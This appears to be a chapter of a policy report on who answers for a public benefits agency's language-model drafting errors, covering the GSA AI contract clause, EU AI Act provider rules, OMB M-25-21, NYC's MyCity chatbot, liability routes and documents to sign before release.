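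A public body may also owe less money than an airline would for bad advice. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a former Navy welder on a disability pension had asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing it. They gave him an outdated limit, and he lost six months of payments by earning more than the current one allowed. The US Supreme Court refused to restore the payments, because officials' bad advice can't authorize a payment that the statute doesn't allow. A model that quotes last year's earnings limit could cause the same loss. The agency would have to correct and explain the error, and it might waive an overpayment, but an American claimant could not count on recovering the lost money. In Britain, an ombudsman can recommend compensation for bad official advice.

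New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to advise small businesses. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that some of its answers would have led people to break the law, for example that employers could take a share of workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. The city strengthened the warnings and kept the chatbot online. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it functionally unusable and said he would close it to save money. The city has since shut it down.

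Questions about MyCity went mostly to the mayor's office, although the chatbot ran on Microsoft's cloud AI service. A business owner who had followed its advice about tips would have been liable to the workers, and American courts rarely stop a city from enforcing a law because an official source misstated it. The chatbot closed nearly two years after the first reports of its errors, which suggests nobody had decided in advance what kind of failure would end the service.

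### The American contract clause

An agency can share responsibility for a model's behavior only with someone who has agreed to take part of it. For US federal agencies, the most important terms are now in GSAR 552.239-7001, a clause that GSA puts into its contracts for language models. Many other departments buy through GSA's contracts, so the clause affects them too.

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), made the contractor responsible for its AI service provider's compliance. It also banned foreign AI systems, including foreign-made components, as Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* explains. The June draft replaced the ban with an instruction to "maximize the use of" models under US control, according to Kramarczyk and Robbins, in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. GSA issued the final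 text at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. It has been mandatory for new solicitations since October 19, 2026. The general rules in Koses (2026), *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, also let contracting officers add such changes to existing contracts if the contractor gets something in return.

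The clause applies when the government buys a language model or a product in which one is a material feature, and the model handles government data. It doesn't apply to tools that a contractor uses only internally. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* sets out three new definitions:

- A fully open model is one whose architecture, weights, training code and training data are all public.
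- An open-weight model has public weights, but the corresponding training code and data are not public.
- An open-LLM component is a part of a system that is available as open-source software.

These definitions matter because of the clause's terms on foreign control. A contractor doesn't have to pass those terms on to suppliers of fully open models and open-source components, but open-weight models are not exempt (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). In the June draft, the test of foreign control included whether the company was incorporated in the United States and whether a foreign government could compel it to act, with some allowance for incidental foreign components (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). A contractor that offered the benefits agency one of Alibaba's Qwen models should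 therefore expect questions about foreign control. Switzerland's Apertus, whose developers publish their data and code, would probably count as fully open.

GSA presumably exempts fully open models because outsiders can inspect them for signs of tampering. That reason is only partly convincing, because confirming that the published data produced the published weights would require repeating the training, which few organizations could afford. But auditors can at least search the published data, and most open-weight models are released without comparable data.

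#### Notice, testing and suspension

The contractor has seven calendar days to tell the agency about a material change that makes the model's output more biased or less accurate, or that weakens its guardrails. The June draft required 30 days' notice before planned changes, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The final deadline is much less useful to the agency because it runs from the day the contractor identifies the change. The benefits agency receives 400 messages a day from people in distress, so about 2,000 could pass through a weakened model in the five working days before the notice arrived. The contractor must separately report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.

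When a contractor replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the old and new versions at the same time. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) gives the minimum periods as 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. The main parts of the benefits agency's release test take about 35 hours to grade, so either period would be enough if caseworkers were free to do it. A contractor that resells another company's model only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to arrange access to the successor.

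Agencies may run their own automated tests on the system as deployed, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools. The tests can cover bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the last phrase could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that the clause still left officials some room to compel a vendor to act, but less than the drafts had. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) includes both reactions.

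The government may also suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor resolved the performance problem. The broader right is mostly good for the benefits agency because a manager can stop a faulty model without first proving a breach. But a political appointee could also stop a model that works well, so the agency would still need its second model.

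#### What the money covers

If the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs (the cost of taking the system out of service) is capped at 25% of the affected order. For an $80,300 order, roughly a year of the agency's drafting at mid-range prices, the cap is about $20,000. That might pay for much of the work of moving to another model, but writing every reply by hand would cost an extra $140,000 a day in caseworkers' time. The cap is unrelated to compensation for claimants.

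GSA's clause takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, which matters most to an agency that tunes a model through a vendor. Under Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use*, for example, the company accepts no liability in connection with the creation of a customer's tuned models. GSA's clause would override that term where the two conflict, but it doesn't guarantee that a tuned model will behave well. An agency that wants such a guarantee has to negotiate it and include a test and a pass mark in the contract.

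Zava also points out that the contractor must delete government data and custom developments, including tuned weights, when a contract ends, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. That protects claimants whose details the model may have memorized. But the agency may need the tuned model to investigate a contested letter, so it should ask for a copy before the contract ends.

#### Which rights survive on each route

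The next table shows how the clause applies to four arrangements. In the last one, the agency's own staff download, tune and run an open-weight model, so there is no contractor-supplied model for the clause to cover.

| Right under the clause | Commercial API | Contractor hosts an open model | Contractor tunes, agency runs the result | Agency does everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-day notice of a harmful change | Yes | Yes, for changes the host identifies | Only while the contractor maintains the model | No |
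| 72-hour notice of a violation | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the contractor's work | No |
| Time to test a successor | 30 or 15 days; less certain through a reseller | The same | Only if the contract includes new versions | Not needed, since the old weights stay |
| Testing | Contractor must help | Contractor must help | Agency can test freely | Agency can test freely |
| Suspension | Yes | Yes | Agency switches the model off | Agency switches the model off |
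| Money toward decommissioning | Up to 25% of the order | Up to 25% of the order | Up to 25% of the tuning order | None |

The in-house agency loses very little by having no contractual right to test or suspend the model, because it can do both without anyone's permission. It does lose any right to be warned or compensated by someone else. If Google discovered a serious fault in Gemma, it might publish a notice, but the benefits agency's systems engineer would have to see it. This is one reason to include the developer's announcements in the daily patching check.

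Some arrangements can fall between the last two columns. An agency might own the servers but hire a company's engineers to tune and monitor the model. The clause covers AI development and monitoring work on a model that processes government data, so the agency would probably keep many of these rights. The contract should describe the work in those terms, not just as general IT support.

### Who should answer for an open model

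The hardest part of drafting GSA's AI clause concerned open models that one company publishes and another runs. If a contractor hosts Gemma for the benefits agency, the contractor sees claimants' letters but had no part in training the model, while Google, which trained it, never sees the letters. GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, and Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, describes how Nvidia and Palantir each argued that the June draft put duties on the wrong company.

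Nvidia objected to passing duties up to the model's publisher. The June draft required contractors to extend its terms through the whole supply chain, but a company that only publishes weights can't safeguard data it never receives, and it has no contract through which anyone could impose the terms. Nvidia argued that the rule would exclude open models from government work altogether because their publishers could never comply. It proposed that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Two trade groups, the Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026) and the Association for Competitive Technology (2026), made similar requests on behalf of developers of open-weight models.

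Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, objected to leaving the duties with the platform. In its comment, the company called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's model does, since the provider didn't design the model and the model's behavior is partly random. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule, partly because it said GSA lacked the authority to make a government-wide rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) similarly argued that contractors can be responsible only for what they control.

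If GSA had accepted both arguments in full, only the agency would have answered for a hosted open model. Nvidia's argument seems stronger. Both companies have an interest in the outcome, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, but a publisher can't protect letters it has never received. Palantir is right that it can't change how another company trained a model, but it does control which models it offers, which versions it runs, what filters it puts around them, how much it tests them first and how quickly it withdraws a bad one. A contract could hold a host responsible for those five things without making it responsible for every sentence the model writes.

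The final clause is close to Nvidia's position. Its terms pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. The prime contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause. It must use best efforts to vet its subcontractors but doesn't have to guarantee the result. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, welcomed many of the changes but still saw areas that could discourage technology companies from selling to the government. Palantir did not respond to Will's requests for comment on the final text.

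So no one outside the benefits agency is responsible for a fault in an open model's original training. The host must notify the agency of harmful changes and help it test, but can reasonably reply that a weakness was already in the weights when Google published them. An agency that buys Claude or GPT directly from the developer doesn't face this split, because the same company trained the model and runs it.

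### When Europe treats the modifier as the provider

In the European Union, the AI Act puts most duties on the "provider", roughly whoever develops an AI model or system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. An agency that uses someone else's system is normally a "deployer", with fewer duties. The Act has two separate rules for deciding whether fine-tuning makes the agency a provider.

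The first concerns general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act itself doesn't settle who is responsible after someone modifies one. The European Commission addressed this in guidelines in July 2025. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10²³ operations (about 3.3 × 10²²), or a third of 10²⁵ for the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

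The benefits agency would come nowhere near this. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. Suppose the agency tunes a model of 31 billion weights on 3,000 letters, each with its message and the relevant rules, for 3,500 tokens per example. Three passes make 31.5 million tokens, so the computing is

6 × 31 billion × 31.5 million ≈ 5.9 × 10¹⁸ operations,

which is less than one five-thousandth of the lower substitute figure. The guideline could matter to a national language project. A 70-billion-weight model trained further on 200 billion tokens, as one version of SEA-LION was, takes about 8 × 10²² operations by the same formula. That is over the substitute figure, though probably far below a third of what the original developer spent. Even a modifier who crosses the line has to document only the modification and the new training data.

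For high-risk systems, the amount of computing does not affect whether an agency becomes the provider. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Under Article 25, an agency becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

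An agency can become the provider of a high-risk AI system without changing any weights. If a benefits agency connects a general model to claimants' files through an API and asks it to recommend whose payments to stop, it has given the model a high-risk purpose and becomes the provider, just as it would with a tuned model on its own servers. The original developer must then cooperate and supply information, unless it has clearly stated in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An agency should therefore read the vendor's usage policy before building anything that decides entitlements.

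Drafting replies for a caseworker to check is a borderline case. The Act exempts systems on the list if they do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and don't profile people. A model that fills in the date of the next payment would probably be exempt, but one that works out whether a weekend job reduces someone's benefit is much closer to assessing entitlement, and the agency would need to record why it thought the exemption applied.

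The 2026 amendments to the Act postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from August 2, 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses, such as benefits decisions, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. High-risk systems intended for public authorities that are already in service by then have until August 2, 2030 to comply. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

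The Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the businesses and agencies that build on them, but it exempts most models released under a free and open license. An agency that becomes the provider of a high-risk system built on an exempt model would have to write its own technical documentation using whatever the developer chose to publish.

The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and covers medically recognized psychological harm. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. It is doubtful whether this rule covers a public agency that tunes a model only for its own caseworkers, because the directive concerns commercial activity. It might well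 cover a company that tunes the model for the agency.

### The American rules for high-impact AI

The US government's own rules apply to the use of AI, so they are the same for a rented model and an in-house one. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, calls a use high-impact when the model's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even if a human makes the final decision. Since April 2026, federal agencies have had to follow seven minimum practices for such uses or stop them:

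1. Test the system before deployment, in conditions like those it will meet.
2. Complete an impact assessment, including a signature from whoever accepts the risk.
3. Monitor its performance and look for harm.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight and a way to intervene.
6. Offer people affected by a decision a consistent way to appeal or get a remedy.
7. Ask users and the public for feedback and take account of it.

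An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing, for example if following it would make people less safe overall. The memorandum doesn't bind state governments, which run many American benefit programs.

If the benefits agency were federal, it would probably have to treat the model as high-impact, because caseworkers spend about three minutes on each draft and many letters about entitlement would rest mainly on what the model wrote. The agency's release test and weekly sampling would cover much of the first and third practices, and caseworkers already read every letter. The agency would still have to write an impact assessment and consult claimants. A vendor can help with the testing evidence, but it can't run an appeals process or consult claimants about the letters.

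### One letter on three routes

Suppose a claimant writes on Monday that her housing payment is late and that she no longer sees a reason to go on. The model drafts a reply that gives the payment date as the 14th but doesn't address the rest of her message. A caseworker who has checked 90 drafts that day sends it. On Wednesday the claimant's sister phones the agency from a hospital.

The first steps are the same whether the agency fine-tunes its own model or uses a commercial service. A trained member of staff speaks to the family, and the systems engineer preserves the message, the prompt and the draft. Staff then look for other people who were sent a letter without the crisis line. The agency received about 8,000 messages from people in distress over the last 20 working days, and a short program can list the replies that left it out. If 1% of the replies left it out, 80 people need a phone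 call, which takes 20 hours at 15 minutes each.

| | Commercial API | Hosted open model | Tuned in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices | The family, a caseworker or the weekly sample | The same | The same |
| Who stops it | The agency, by routing such mail to staff | The agency, the same way | The agency, which can also remove the adapter |
| Who reports | The agency to its own leadership; the vendor to the agency if it changed the model or broke the clause | The agency; the host for its own changes | The agency |
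| Who repairs | The agency changes the prompt; only the vendor can change the model | The agency changes the prompt; the host can swap the model or add filters | The agency changes the prompt, data or weights |
| Who compensates | The agency, if the law allows; recovery from the vendor depends on the contract | The agency; the host answers only for its own part | The agency, with nobody to recover from |
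| Who explains | The agency, with limited help from the vendor | The agency, which can run the same weights itself | The agency, with full evidence |

No outsider would have caught this before the sister called. The vendor of a commercial API may scan traffic for abuse, but a polite letter about a payment date looks harmless. The caseworker was the safeguard on every route, and a weak one after 90 drafts. On the first two routes, the contractor might have warned the agency if it had noticed that a change weakened the model's guardrails, though possibly only after the letter had gone out.

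The agency can stop the fault without switching off the whole system by sending the 400 messages a day from people in distress to staff, who write the replies themselves. At seven extra minutes each, that takes about 47 hours a day, or six more caseworkers. If the agency has its own model and the tuning caused the problem, as the earlier section on safety training suggests it could, the engineer can also remove the LoRA adapter and return to the untuned model within minutes.

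Reporting duties differ between the United States and the EU. In the United States, the GSA clause requires the contractor to report its violations to the agency, but it doesn't require the agency to report anything. Under M-25-21, an agency whose monitoring finds a serious failure should fix the system or stop using it. In the EU, once the high-risk rules apply, a deployer that discovers a serious incident has to inform the provider immediately. The provider then generally has 15 days to report it to the national authority, or 10 if someone has died. If an agency working in-house has become the provider, it has to report its own serious incidents to the authority.

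On all three routes, staff can add a line to the model's instructions and test it on old messages within a day. A lasting repair takes longer. The in-house team needs roughly three weeks to retrain and retest, but it decides when to start. The API customer can report the problem to the vendor, which may have many more specialists but no particular obligation to hurry, since the contract clause requires notice of harmful changes and sets no deadline for fixing the model. A host that only runs an open model can add a filter, but would probably suggest switching to a different model.

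Compensation is the least certain part. In the United States, the family would usually have to claim under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which covers negligence by federal employees but excludes claims based on misrepresentation or on the negligence of contractors. They would also have to show that the caseworker's failure contributed to the harm, which is difficult with a single letter.

People harmed by a model may be able to sue its developer directly. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed her teenage son's suicide on a companion chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let most of her case go ahead in May 2025, and the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026. That chatbot had exchanged messages with her son for months. A developer would have a much better defense if its model had written one short letter that an official then approved.

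The agency is unlikely to recover its own losses whichever option it chooses. A vendor would point to the caseworker who approved the draft and to the liability limits in its contract. With a downloaded model, the agency has no vendor contract to rely on, and the Apache 2.0 license, which covers most of the open models in the German benchmark, disclaims warranties and liability.

An agency that fine-tunes its own model can give the best explanation when a reply to a claimant leaves out the crisis line. An engineer can re-run the claimant's message through both the tuned model and the original download. If the tuned model omits the line in 60 of 100 drafts and the original omits it in three, the family and the legislature can learn that the agency's own tuning caused the problem. An agency using a commercial API can show that the vendor's model left out the line but may never know why. The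 family gets a less satisfactory answer, but the agency is in a more comfortable position, and officials choosing between the routes may be tempted to give that comfort too much weight.

### Papers to sign before release

Much of the confusion that week would come from questions the agency could have answered in advance, such as who can turn the model off and who speaks to the sister. Four short documents would settle most of these questions, and an agency needs all four whether it rents a model or runs its own.

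The first document names the owner and a deputy. The owner comes from the benefits service because the decision to send machine-drafted letters to claimants is about benefits and only partly about technology. The document makes the owner responsible for deciding on release and for answering complaints, auditors and legislators. If a contractor hosts or tunes the model, the document should also list the contractor's contact for urgent calls and the notices under the clause that the contractor has to send.

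The second is a change log. Each entry records the date, what changed, why, who approved it and which test followed. The log covers changes to the weights, adapters, instructions, rulebook and serving software, any of which could have altered the claimant's letter. An API customer also logs every vendor notice and the day it arrived. When staff look for the cause on Wednesday, they can start with whatever changed shortly before the first bad letter.

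The third is the signed release test. It contains the pass marks the agency wrote beforehand, the results, and the checksum or version name of the exact model tested. The owner signs it, and somebody other than the engineer who trained the model should confirm the results. If the owner releases a model that missed a pass mark, the owner records the reason in the same document. For a federal agency, the signature could also serve as the risk acceptance that M-25-21 requires in an impact assessment.

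The last document gives staff the authority to stop the model. New York's chatbot stayed online for almost two years after the first reports of illegal advice, and an engineer or team leader at the benefits agency could hesitate in the same way if they had to persuade a manager first. The document should let the systems engineer on call and the head of any caseworker team stop the model without asking anyone, and it should protect them from blame if the alarm is false. It should also set a few fixed triggers. For example, if the model ignores a mention of suicide in two letters in one week, all such mail would go to staff until the owner signs a new test. Stopping a model that was working properly costs the agency some overtime, so the triggers can be sensitive. Restarting should take longer and need the owner's signature. Staff can practice stopping and restarting on the day each year when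 they run the mail on the second model.
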